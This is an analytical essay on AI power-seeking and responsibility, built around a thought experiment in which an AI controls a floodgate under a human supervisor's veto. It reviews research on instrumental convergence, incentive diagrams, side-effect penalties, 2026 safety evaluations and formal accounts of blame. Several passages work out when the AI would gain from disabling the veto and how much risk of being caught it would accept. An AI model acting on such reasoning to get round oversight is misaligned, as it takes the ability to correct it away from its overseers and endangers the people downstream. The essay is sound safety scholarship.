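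Goal robust power resembles stability but concerns an agent's success rather than a causal link. Like stability, it requires someone to choose which changes in circumstances count. The generator and the disabled veto both make the floodgate AI's plans more robust if its goal is to keep the river low, but neither does if its goal is to keep the gate shut, because no override ever opens the gate.

Levinstein and Rushing argue that an AI with distant goals will predictably seek goal robust power. But they think resource control is what makes an AI dangerous, and that seeking goal robust power need not lead to it. A mathematician who wants to prove theorems will cross the street for ten million dollars but may not spend half a lifetime getting rich. Most people would take the money, but many would refuse to be president. An AI that wanted to calculate digits of π might not seize chip factories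 if an economy that could keep inventing and making chips would serve its goal more reliably. They also describe cases where seeking goal robust power could lead to resource control, such as an AI that regards people as a threat to its survival or needs a raw material that they need too. They conclude that we should be agnostic about dangerous power-seeking until we know more about an AI's goals, though they personally estimate its probability at 25 per cent.

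In the floodgate case, the generator and the disabled veto illustrate the difference between the two notions. Both help the AI's plan survive a change in circumstances, but only disabling the veto necessarily takes a decision away from a person.

### The dispute over power-seeking by default

Many arguments that advanced AI is dangerous rely on instrumental convergence. This is the idea that some things, such as survival and money, are useful for nearly any goal, so agents with very different goals will pursue them. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tests whether power is one of these things. He represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events. Each strategy produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to every final outcome, and an agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

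The floodgate AI can give the gate any chance of opening from 0 to 0.97 by randomising its command. Disabling the veto raises the upper limit to 0.99. The new range includes the old one, so the AI has more power in Tarsney's simplest sense.

He then asks what an agent would choose if we knew nothing about its goals. He gives it a random utility function, from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no set of preferences, and gives complete indifference zero probability. Such an agent is more likely than not to choose a larger range of outcomes over a smaller one contained in it. His theorems assume at least three outcomes, but the gate's two are enough to show the reasoning. Suppose disabling the veto has no downside. Half of all random agents prefer an open gate, so they disable the veto. The other half prefer a shut gate, which they can already guarantee, so they choose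 at random whether to disable it. The probability that a random agent disables the veto is therefore ½ + ½ × ½ = 0.75.

Tarsney proves a stronger result for cases where the new range extends the old one in every direction. A random agent will then choose the larger range with probability 1. Disabling the veto does not meet this condition, because it adds nothing for an agent that wants the gate shut.

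He also proves that when neither range includes the other, which is often the case, no ranking of situations by power can always predict a random agent's choice. Suppose there are three outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one of them and leave the other two equally likely, or raise one to a probability of 3/5 and leave the others at 1/5 each. An agent that likes two outcomes and hates the third does better by ruling out the third, which gives it a good outcome with certainty instead of with probability 4/5. An agent that likes only one outcome does better by raising that one, which gives it a probability of 3/5 instead of 1/2. Predicting which of these powers an AI will want therefore requires knowing something about its goals.

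The prediction becomes stronger again when an agent could get absolute or near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome is attractive whatever the agent wants. Tarsney thinks convergence may be of little use for predicting what AI systems will do in a world like today's, where even the most powerful agents cannot hope to get that much power and pursuing power is risky.

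Suppose that the AI in the floodgate example cares only about opening the gate tonight, and that if the supervisor catches it tampering with the button, the operator will weld the gate shut. If p is the probability of being caught, tampering is worthwhile when (1 − p) × 0.99 is greater than 0.97, so the AI would accept a risk of up to about 2 per cent. But if it wants a *dangerous* opening, and an attentive supervisor would allow only 5 per cent of those, its chance of success without tampering is 0.05 × 0.99, or about 0.05. It would then accept a risk of up to 95 per cent. An AI's incentive to disable a veto therefore depends on how often the supervisor would block what that AI wants, which can be far more often than the supervisor blocks routine openings.

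Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that the usual arguments establish anything catastrophic. He separates three claims: that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would pursue those things, and that these agents would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded. He calls the third claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

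He raises three objections to Turner and colleagues' theorems, which show that most ways of assigning rewards to states favour keeping options open, and therefore avoiding shutdown. The first is that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering people. An AI could seek a better position from which to help humanity or save the whales.

The second objection concerns how the theorems count options. They represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave. Thorstad replaces it with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent also can't leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Either telling AI systems about Dreamland would easily fix the danger, or a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland much like a single shutdown state, in which case we can learn little about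 what agents will do by counting states. Counting levels in the graded measure had a similar weakness.

Thorstad's third objection is that we can't infer what an actual agent will do from what most reshuffled goals would favour. If someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, swapping the two values produces a robber. But the person's upbringing made the swapped values unlikely, so it wasn't luck that they didn't become one. Thorstad expects training to do something similar for AI systems.

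This last objection is strong against anyone who predicts that AI systems will have random goals, but Tarsney doesn't, and he says he has given no argument that the goals of actual systems will be anything close to random. Thorstad's own evidence about training is thin. He asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused and gave good moral reasons. A sensible answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a system will act when a safeguard blocks a goal it is pursuing over many steps.

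Tarsney disagrees with Levinstein and Rushing less than their papers' titles suggest, because they use different notions of power. Tarsney's theorems, like those of Turner and colleagues, concern goal agnostic power. Levinstein and Rushing's prediction that AI systems will prepare for changed circumstances concerns goal robust power. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires resource control, and no theorem about goal agnostic or goal robust power establishes it without further assumptions about the AI's goals and about whether people must lose what the AI gains.

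In Tarsney's example, a group of friends ordering pizza are all so deferential that they would accept anyone's suggestion, so each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Like multi-agent POWER, this result holds everyone else's behaviour fixed. The floodgate AI would therefore gain no power by disconnecting the veto button of a supervisor who would never use it. This makes Tarsney's notion suited to predicting what an AI has reason to do, but assessing what people would lose requires the test that keeps the veto.

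### Intended influence and side effects

If lightning destroyed the veto button, the AI's control would rise on every measure by as much as if the AI had destroyed it, but nobody would accuse the AI of seeking power. A rise in control is evidence of power-seeking only if the AI caused it, and did so because the extra control was useful.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a formal test of usefulness. They use a causal influence diagram, which is a diagram of a causal model with special nodes for the agent's decision and its utility, the quantity it tries to maximise. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy, there is some alternative decision d such that

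E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U].

E[U] is the utility the agent can expect from its optimal policy. The left-hand side sets X to the value it would have had if the agent had decided d, and changes nothing else except what follows from X. If the two sides differ, it matters to the agent that its decision affects X.

Suppose the AI can disconnect the button before it sends the command "open", and that its utility is 1 if the gate opens and 0 otherwise. The optimal policy is to disconnect the button, which gives an expected utility of 0.99. If the button worked as though the AI had left it alone, expected utility would be 0.97. These values differ, so the AI has an instrumental control incentive on the button.

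Now suppose the AI's utility depends only on finishing a maintenance routine, which happens to restart the supervisor's console and disconnect the button. The state of the button makes no difference to the AI's utility, so the AI has no incentive to control it, and the loss of the veto is a side effect.

The diagram alone can rule out an incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove that an AI can have an incentive to control X only if arrows lead from its decision to X and from X to its utility. In their main example, an algorithm chooses posts to get as many clicks as possible. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so the algorithm may have an incentive to change the opinions, perhaps because emotional people's clicks are easier to predict. Rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions would remove the arrow from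 the user's opinions to utility. At the floodgate, designers could similarly reward the AI for commands that a separate model predicts an attentive supervisor would approve, so that disconnecting the button would not increase its reward.

A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. If the supervisor would never veto, the path from the button to the gate remains, but expected utility is 0.99 whether or not the button works, so the AI has no incentive to disable it. An analyst who models only normal nights will also find no incentive to disable the veto, for the same reason that conditional control did not change.

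Under an earlier version of the theory, an agent had an incentive to control anything it would benefit from controlling, whether or not it could. As Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, a chess program would then always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately. Requiring an arrow from the decision to X excludes outcomes the agent cannot affect. For example, the floodgate AI might benefit from fewer storms, but this doesn't count as an incentive to control the weather because the AI cannot affect it.

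Carey and colleagues also warn about proxies. Suppose the AI is rewarded when the gate responds quickly, and waiting for the supervisor's console slows the gate down. The AI has an incentive to reduce the delay but no incentive to disable the veto, yet bypassing the console does both. Everitt and colleagues add that their diagrams do not show how strong an incentive is, and that using them requires knowing the causal relationships first.

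*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses the same graphical criteria to give a formal account of intention, in which an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome helps it achieve utility. An investigator could use this account to distinguish an AI that removed the veto intentionally from one that removed it by accident. The town downstream has lost its human check in both cases, so the operator should reconnect the button before investigating intent.

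### Gains compared with what?

Because harmful side effects give an agent no incentive to avoid them, designers may add a penalty for changing the world more than a task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

task reward − β × (distance between the actual state and a baseline state),

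where β sets the weight of the penalty. A penalty on gaining power has the same form, since a gain is always a gain over something. They compare three baselines:

- The **starting state** is how things were when the agent began.
- The **inaction** baseline is how things would be now if the agent had never done anything.
- The **stepwise inaction** baseline is how things would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

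Krakovna and colleagues tested each baseline in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. With the starting state as the baseline, most penalties led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because eating it is an irreversible change. They call this interference. In another, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it breaks. With the inaction baseline, many penalties led the agent to collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. They call this offsetting. The stepwise baseline avoided both problems because it penalises each change only once, when the agent makes it.

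The same differences arise with the veto. Suppose the penalty applies to any difference between the actual state of the veto button and its baseline state:

| Event | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI disconnects a working button | penalty for as long as it stays disconnected | penalty for as long as it stays disconnected | one penalty |
| The operator removes the button for repairs | penalty, so the AI has a reason to obstruct the repairs | no penalty | no penalty |
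| The AI earns a reward for fixing a button that was about to fail | no penalty | penalty, so the AI has a reason to break the button again | one penalty, with nothing to gain from breaking it again |

Stepwise inaction looks best, but its penalties depend on what would happen if the agent did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing would lead to a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if the veto button stays connected only while the AI keeps sending a signal, doing nothing disconnects it, so an AI that deliberately disconnected the button would get no penalty.

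The way distance is measured also matters. Krakovna and colleagues tested whether agents would disable an off switch that might stop them from reaching a goal. With the starting state as the baseline, no agents disabled the switch. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled it when the penalty counted only losses in what they could reach or achieve, but not when it also counted gains. This is presumably because an inactive agent would have been switched off, so an agent that stays on can do more than the baseline, and a penalty on losses alone does not discourage that. They had no results for the stepwise baseline in this test.

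The baseline determines what the AI's present position is compared with, but it doesn't settle which backgrounds to include, and those determine what counts as a better position. If the penalty is proportional to the rise in average control, the AI is penalized 0.02β for disabling the veto and 0.01β for installing the generator, so an attack on oversight is penalized only slightly more than a useful repair. If the penalty uses control with the veto kept and power cuts assumed away, the AI is penalized β for disabling the veto and nothing for installing the generator.

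### Two evaluations from 2026

Evaluations of real AI systems also assume that some overrides won't occur. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. Both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The network had stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in.

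The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and it says the results do not reflect performance in public use, where safeguards are on. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Safeguards and defenders are both overrides, so the figure is conditional on their absence, like the figure for the floodgate AI's control on nights when nobody vetoes.

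Conditional figures like this one help in judging how much depends on the safeguards. They support the conclusion that if the safeguards failed and nobody was watching, these models could compromise a fairly secure network. They do not give the chance that someone using the public version could break into a company whose staff respond to intrusions. Even under the tested conditions, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts do not prove that it always succeeds, since a model with a 78 per cent success rate would manage 12 in a row about one time in twenty. The results also do not show that the models seek power, because the institute told them to break in and so tested their ability, not their inclination.

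The other evaluation, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that misalignment in Anthropic's models poses little risk. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from some other kinds of misalignment. These are different reasons for expecting no catastrophe: the models couldn't cause one, wouldn't try, or wouldn't get past the safeguards.

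METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

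The METR verdict resembles a finding that the floodgate AI is harmless because someone has welded the gate shut. The AI's average control over the gate is then 0, whether or not the veto works and whatever the AI wants. The finding is correct and is enough to decide whether the town is safe tonight. But it is no evidence that the supervisor's veto works, and it stops being true once someone cuts the weld. The verdict likewise supports a low estimate of risk for the models it covered, as of July 2026, but not for more capable models with the same safeguards.

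That limit may matter soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating research and development. This is a different capability from acting covertly, so it doesn't overturn the October verdict. But it does mean that Anthropic needs evidence about its safeguards that would still hold if the models could cause a catastrophe. Testing safeguards on a model that couldn't do much harm without them reveals little about whether they work.

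## How the choice changes judgments of responsibility

If a safeguard fails and someone is harmed, investigators have to decide who is responsible. Suppose that one night the power is on, the AI chooses "open", the supervisor doesn't veto, and the valley floods. Either the AI or the supervisor could have prevented the flood. How much responsibility each bears depends on which alternatives the investigators take seriously, the same kind of choice that changed the measures of control.

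### The supervisor who did nothing

With the power on, the flood follows the equation

Flood = Command × (1 − Veto)

Halpern and Hitchcock analyse a household case of the same form. A homeowner goes on holiday in hot, dry weather, the neighbour doesn't water the flowers, and they die:

Death = Hot × (1 − Watered)

The heat corresponds to the AI's command, and the neighbour's failure to water corresponds to the supervisor's failure to veto. The flowers would have lived if the weather had been cool or if the neighbour had watered them, so both the heat and the neighbour's failure to water pass the but-for test.

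Philosophers accept the equation but disagree about whether the neighbour's failure to water the flowers is a cause. Beebee and Moore deny that omissions cause anything. Lewis and Schaffer count them as genuine causes, and Dowe and Hall give them a secondary status. McGrath counts the neighbour's omission as a cause only if the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers.

Halpern and Hitchcock reproduce all four views by changing the normality ordering. At the floodgate, the witness for the AI's command is a world in which the AI chose "close", and the witness for the supervisor's inaction is a world in which the supervisor vetoed. A witness must be at least as normal as what happened, so the verdict on the supervisor depends on where the veto ranks:

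| View of omissions | Where a veto ranks | Did the supervisor's inaction cause the flood? |
|---|---|---|
| Never causes | below what happened | no |
| Full causes | level, or nearly level, with the AI choosing "close" | yes, about as much as the command did |
| Lesser causes | at least level with what happened, but well below the AI choosing "close" | yes, but less than the command did |
| Causes only if there was a duty | at least level with what happened only if the supervisor was supposed to veto | only if there was a duty |

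The view that omissions are never causes requires a clear distinction between omissions and actions, which is hard to draw. Halpern and Hitchcock ask whether an action hero who holds her breath in poison gas is doing something or merely not breathing. The supervisor's console raises the same problem. If openings go ahead unless someone presses "veto", a supervisor who lets one through has omitted something. If they go ahead only when someone presses "allow", the supervisor has acted. On this view, an operator could therefore make the supervisor a cause just by replacing the "veto" button with an "allow" button.

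Counting every omission as a full cause, by contrast, identifies too many causes. All the neighbours failed to water the flowers, so all of them would be causes of the flowers' death, including those nobody had asked to help. Everyone in town who could have blocked the gate with a truck would likewise be a cause of the flood.

McGrath's view suits an accident investigation better, because it picks out the supervisor and leaves out the town. It is less clear what to say when a rule exists but nobody expects the person to follow it. Jonathan Livengood raised the case of a neighbour who agreed to water the flowers but is known to be unreliable. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that such a neighbour is just as culpable, but that people would see the neighbour as less of a cause and put some of the responsibility on the homeowner who chose them. A dam operator who gives the night shift to a supervisor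 known to fall asleep is in the homeowner's position.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Even if everyone agrees that the AI and the supervisor both caused the flood, one may seem more responsible than the other. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility as

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. If something is not a cause at all, its degree is 0. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each winning vote already matters, and the degree is 1.

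The flood depended directly on both the AI's command and the missing veto, so k is 0 for each, and the AI and the supervisor each have a degree of 1. These degrees are not shares of a fixed total. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) point out in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* that the law similarly doesn't reduce a murderer's sentence merely because there were accomplices.

The measure does respond to how the veto works:

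| Arrangement | AI | Each supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| One supervisor with a veto | 1 | 1 |
| Two supervisors, either of whom can veto | 1 | 1 |
| Two supervisors who must both press to veto | 1 | 1/2 |

In the last arrangement, one supervisor's inaction matters only if the other presses, so one thing has to change first.

Counting changes also lets an AI lower its responsibility by repeating a command. If the AI sends "open" three times, and any one of the commands would have been enough, each command has a degree of only 1/3. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) extends the measure to sequences of actions so that an agent can't lower its responsibility by increasing the number of its own actions that would have to change.

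Unlike the measures above, the degree of blame accounts for what an agent knew. It averages the degree of responsibility over the situations the agent considers possible, and was 1/10 for each of the ten marksmen. Chockler and Halpern also imagine a doctor whose drug kills a patient with high blood pressure. The degree of blame may be 0 given what the doctor believed, but it is high given what the doctor would have known after reading the literature and checking the patient's blood pressure.

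The supervisor's blame varies in the same way. Suppose the supervisor thought one opening in a thousand would cause a flood, but an unread warning on the console gave the chance as one in two. The degree of blame for not vetoing is 0.001 by the supervisor's own beliefs, 0.5 by the beliefs the supervisor should have had, and close to 1 by what everyone knows about the opening after the flood. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have used each of these three states of knowledge. An inquiry that doesn't specify which one it is using could defend almost any figure.

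### Blame, cost and reliance on others

A person may also have had a good reason not to prevent the harm. Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, written with Max Kleiman-Weiner, considers Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Tom's death depended entirely on Bob's choice, but few people would blame Bob. The paper defines the blameworthiness of an action a, compared with an alternative a′, as

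(P(outcome if a) − P(outcome if a′)) × (N − extra cost of a′)/N.

A negative difference or a negative extra cost counts as zero. N is larger than the cost of any available action, and increasing N gives cost less weight. The agent's overall blameworthiness is the highest figure across all alternatives.

If cost is ignored, blameworthiness is average control over the harmful outcome, with negative values set to zero. A supervisor who sees that an opening will cause a flood, and whose veto would certainly stop it, has a blameworthiness of 1. If the operator punishes vetoes and the punishment has a cost of 2, blameworthiness falls to 0.8 when N is 10. The choice of N is partly a matter of judgment.

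The AI's blameworthiness depends on the supervisor. In the earlier example, an attentive supervisor let through 5 per cent of dangerous openings and an inattentive one let through 90 per cent. If the AI should have known this, the same dangerous command has a blameworthiness of 0.05 under the attentive supervisor and 0.90 under the inattentive one. This difference may be reasonable if the AI made an honest mistake, because taking a risk is less reckless when someone reliable is checking, but it seems wrong if the AI was trying to flood the valley.

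Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat intention separately. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the action been unable to affect that outcome. In their example, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who is having lunch with Sibella, for an inheritance. Louis would have planted it even if it could not affect Sibella, so he intended only Rufus's death. An AI that sends a dangerous command to cause a flood intends the flood, no matter how likely a veto is.

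A harder problem arises when several people each expect the others to behave badly. Suppose fish stocks will collapse if more than a couple of fishermen overfish. Each believes, perhaps with good reason, that the rest will overfish anyway, so holding back would change almost nothing. Each therefore bears very little blame, even though they all overfish and the stocks collapse. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this disconcerting. They suggest assessing the fishermen as a single agent, whose blameworthiness is close to 1, and then dividing the blame among them, but they leave how to divide it to further research.

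The two-person veto has the same weakness. Pressing alone would achieve nothing, so if each supervisor is certain that the other won't press, each has a blameworthiness of 0, even though together they could easily have stopped the flood.

### Beckers's three conditions

Beckers, in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, holds an agent responsible for an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- **Control:** the agent had control over its action.
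- **Causation:** the action caused the outcome.
- **Belief:** the agent believed it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently.

Beckers takes the control condition to be met whenever an AI's program is running correctly. On this view, the floodgate AI meets the condition because it controls its own command, even on nights when nothing it could do would open the gate.

The belief condition is circular as it stands because it mentions responsibility, so Beckers replaces it with a new test. An agent meets this test if it believed that some alternative would make the outcome less likely, or that some alternative would leave the outcome equally likely but make the agent less likely to cause it.

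Beckers's account and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's disagree about a case in which two assassins both shoot a victim, each certain that the other will shoot. Neither believes that holding fire would make the death less likely, so neither is blameworthy under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. Beckers calls it unacceptable that nobody should be responsible. Each assassin could have avoided *causing* the death without making it any more likely, so both are responsible on Beckers's account, as are the two supervisors who didn't press their buttons.

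Beckers puts the likelihood of the outcome first because an agent could otherwise escape responsibility by making a harm certain. In another example, an assassin thinks there is a 0.6 chance that a colleague's switch will set off a bomb. The assassin turns on a second switch, which guarantees the explosion but, because of the wiring, *reduces* the chance that the assassin's own choice will be a cause from 0.6 to 0.4. An earlier account by Braham and van Hees would excuse the assassin because its only test is whether an agent minimised its chance of causing the harm.

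Beckers's rule has a practical advantage when a human check needs more than one person, because it gives each supervisor a reason to press even when the other seems unlikely to. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure gives them a reason only once somebody assesses them as a pair.

### Pivotality and criticality

These definitions are proposals about how to judge responsibility, and people's actual judgments differ from them in at least one systematic way. Lagnado and colleagues use *pivotality* to mean how close an outcome came to depending on a person, and measure it with Chockler and Halpern's 1/(k + 1). They add *criticality*, how important the person seemed for the outcome before anyone acted.

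Pivotality alone doesn't explain how people judge cases like an assault that any one of several bystanders could have stopped. If nobody helps, every bystander is fully pivotal, however many there are, but people hold a lone bystander more responsible than each member of a crowd. Criticality helps explain this difference. In the model that best fitted people's judgments, a person whose success is necessary has a criticality of 1, and if any of n people could do the job alone, each has a criticality of 1/n.

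To test this, Lagnado and colleagues recruited 40 people online and described teams in a game show. Each player had to click on a moving dot a certain number of times. In some teams everyone had to succeed, in others one success was enough, and some combined the two rules. Participants first rated how critical player A was, and later how responsible A was for the team's result, on scales from "not at all" to "very much".

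When A's criticality stayed the same, responsibility ratings rose with pivotality. A's average rating was 48 when two other results would have had to change before A mattered, 58 when one would have had to change, and 82 or 90 when A was already pivotal. When pivotality stayed the same, ratings rose with criticality, from 31 to 54 in one comparison and from 25 to 66 in another. A model combining both correlated with the ratings at 0.90, compared with 0.77 for pivotality alone and 0.67 for criticality alone.

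Pivotality and criticality sometimes ranked the same cases in opposite order. If four players, including A, all fail when one success would have been enough, A has a pivotality of 1 and a criticality of 1/4. If all four had to succeed, the values are reversed. Participants held A more responsible in the second case.

Two supervisors who fail to veto are in a similar position. If either could have vetoed alone, each has a pivotality of 1 and a criticality of 1/2. If a veto required both, each has a pivotality of 1/2 and a criticality of 1. Chockler and Halpern's measure assigns less responsibility to supervisors who must act together, but people who judged them as they judged the players would assign more. The experiment used simple games and players with equal roles, so it is weak evidence about a supervisor and a machine. Still, it suggests that if an operator adds a second, independent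 supervisor, each will probably feel less responsible, even though either could still prevent a flood.

### Responsibility without control

In the cases so far, both parties could have prevented the flood. Frankfurt argued in 1969 that responsibility doesn't require that ability. Fischer's case of the chip in a voter's brain concerns an action, while Beckers discusses one about an outcome. In Beckers's case, Jones poisons Smith, who dies. Unknown to Jones, Black was watching, and if Jones had not used the poison, Black would have given him a gun and manipulated him into shooting Smith. Smith's death was unavoidable, yet Jones seems clearly responsible for it.

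This case has the same causal structure as the assassin with a backup. The poison caused the death, and Jones believed the death depended on it, so he meets Beckers's conditions.

A floodgate version needs a flood upstream. The river is high, the farmer needs the gate open, and the AI chooses "close" for no good reason. The field floods. A strict supervisor, unknown to the AI, would have vetoed any opening. The AI had no control over whether the gate opened that night, but the accounts of responsibility mostly don't excuse it:

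| Account | Is the AI responsible for the flooded field? |
|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern | degree 1, or 1/2 if we refuse to consider a strict supervisor who fails to veto |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | highly blameworthy if it reasonably expected the gate to obey, and not at all if it knew about the supervisor |
| Beckers | responsible in either case, because by choosing "open" it could have avoided causing the flood |

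In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza explain such cases by distinguishing two kinds of control. Regulative control is the power to bring about one outcome or another, which Jones lacks. Guidance control, which is enough for responsibility, depends on the mechanism that actually produced the action. That mechanism must be the agent's own and must respond to reasons, meaning that an agent acting on it would recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern and, in at least some circumstances, act on a good reason to do otherwise.

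To apply the test, we leave out the standby intervener and vary the reasons for acting. If Jones would have put the poison away on seeing a police officer at the door, his ordinary deliberation responds to reasons, and Black's presence doesn't change that. For the AI, engineers could run copies of the software with different river levels and messages from the farmer. If the software opens the gate when its inputs show that the field will flood, it responds to at least one relevant reason. If it closes the gate every Tuesday regardless of the river level or the messages, it doesn't respond to any, and we should look for responsibility among the people who installed it.

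The main difficulty is deciding what counts as the same mechanism, and Fischer and Ravizza have no general rule for this. If we describe the mechanism so narrowly that it includes every input it received, it could never have produced anything else. If we describe it as "whatever determines the position of the gate", it includes the strict supervisor, and no reason given to the AI would lead to the gate opening. Holding the mechanism fixed while leaving out Black excludes some background conditions, so guidance control still requires deciding which ones to count. For an AI, someone has to decide whether a filter that blocks some of its commands is part of the AI or part of its surroundings.

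I think Frankfurt's conclusion holds despite this objection for outcomes an agent actually caused. Saying the field would have flooded anyway is a poor defence of the AI's decision, just as it would be a poor defence of Jones.

An unused override doesn't clear an agent of responsibility for damage it caused, but a disabled one can clear a person who failed to prevent the damage. Suppose the supervisor sees a dangerous opening and decides to ignore it, but the veto button had already come loose and would not have worked. This resembles the case of John, who ignored a drowning child he could not have reached because of sharks. The supervisor's inaction did not cause the flood, so by Beckers's causal condition the supervisor is not responsible for it, though still answerable for not trying.

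### How people judge an AI and its user

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies of how people divide responsibility when a human and an AI both contribute to a harm. Participants from the UK and the US read a short story in which someone loses money because of hacked bank accounts. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the outcome, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen the outcome.

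In the first study, a user asked an AI to make money, and the AI chose to do so by hacking. The 50 participants gave the AI an average causality rating of 80 and the user 42. The second study, with about 160 participants, varied how much the AI decided for itself, and the third, with 160, swapped the roles of the human and the AI. Rounded averages were:

| Story | Human: cause | AI: cause | Human: blame | AI: blame |
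|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI carries it out | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI decides to seek power, and chooses hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders the hacking, human carries it out | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

People usually see whoever is closest to the outcome as the main cause, but participants in this study gave a higher causality rating to a human who ordered the hacking than to the AI that did it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants thought the AI had little freedom to refuse. When the roles were reversed, participants did not excuse a human who followed an AI's order in the same way. For every role that the human and the AI swapped, participants gave the human a higher causality rating than the AI in the same role.

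Participants did not give significantly higher causality ratings to an AI that set out to gain power than to one that chose a harmful way to make money. This is surprising if people see power-seeking as a distinct danger, but participants may have been rating the decision to hack, which the AI made in both stories.

The fourth study added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the developer knew from testing that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway. In the other, the developer skipped the tests. In both versions, participants saw the developer as a major cause. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user, significantly so when the user had only asked for money, but hardly changed their ratings of the AI.

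The last study split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, the user's causality rating was 25, compared with 51 when the story described a single AI. Participants rated the language model 69 and the tool 78. They could have given every party a high rating, so the task didn't force them to lower the user's. A company could therefore make its customers, or its own staff, look less responsible just by describing its product as several components.

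These results come from one kind of story, in which nobody had a veto. The closest case is the user in the fourth study who left the AI unsupervised, but that story also differed in other ways. The studies don't show how people would judge a supervisor who watched a dangerous opening and let it happen.

### Registering duties in advance

If investigators count an omission as a cause only when someone had a duty to act, they need a record of who had which duties. *AUDITA* (August 2026) describes an auditing system that builds this record into its causal model. Every agent signs its messages and lists in each one the earlier messages it is acting on. If someone fails to do what a registered duty required, the missing act becomes a variable in the model, just as a sent command does.

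After an accident, the system first discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome. It then applies the modified Halpern-Pearl definition and gives each remaining cause a degree of

1/(size of the cause + number of other variables held fixed).

Finally, the system replays the incident without each cause to check that the outcome disappears or becomes less likely. At the floodgate, the AI's command and the missing veto would each have a degree of 1, as in Chockler and Halpern's measure. The system then distinguishes the AI from the supervisor by checking whether each breached a duty. If nobody had registered a duty to veto, the supervisor's inaction would not appear in the model.

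The system's designers tested it on simulated incidents structured like real robot accidents, using an error score that is 0 when the reported degrees of responsibility are exactly right. On omissions, the full system scored 0, while a version without duties and language models asked to name who was to blame both scored 0.5. In 74 further incidents, a machine struck a worker during maintenance because someone had failed to issue a halt. The system blamed only the omission, while language models blamed an innocent party in 67 to 100 per cent of runs unless the list of suspects included the one who had failed to issue the halt.

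The benchmark's correct answers rest on the same theory of responsibility as the system, so the perfect scores show that the system applies the theory accurately, but not that the theory is fair. A test on language models solving maths problems together is more informative about ordinary failures, though its correct answers are also based on duties. In that test, the version that could run without an answer key had an error of 0.159, compared with 0.408 without duties and 0.589 for a language model acting as judge.

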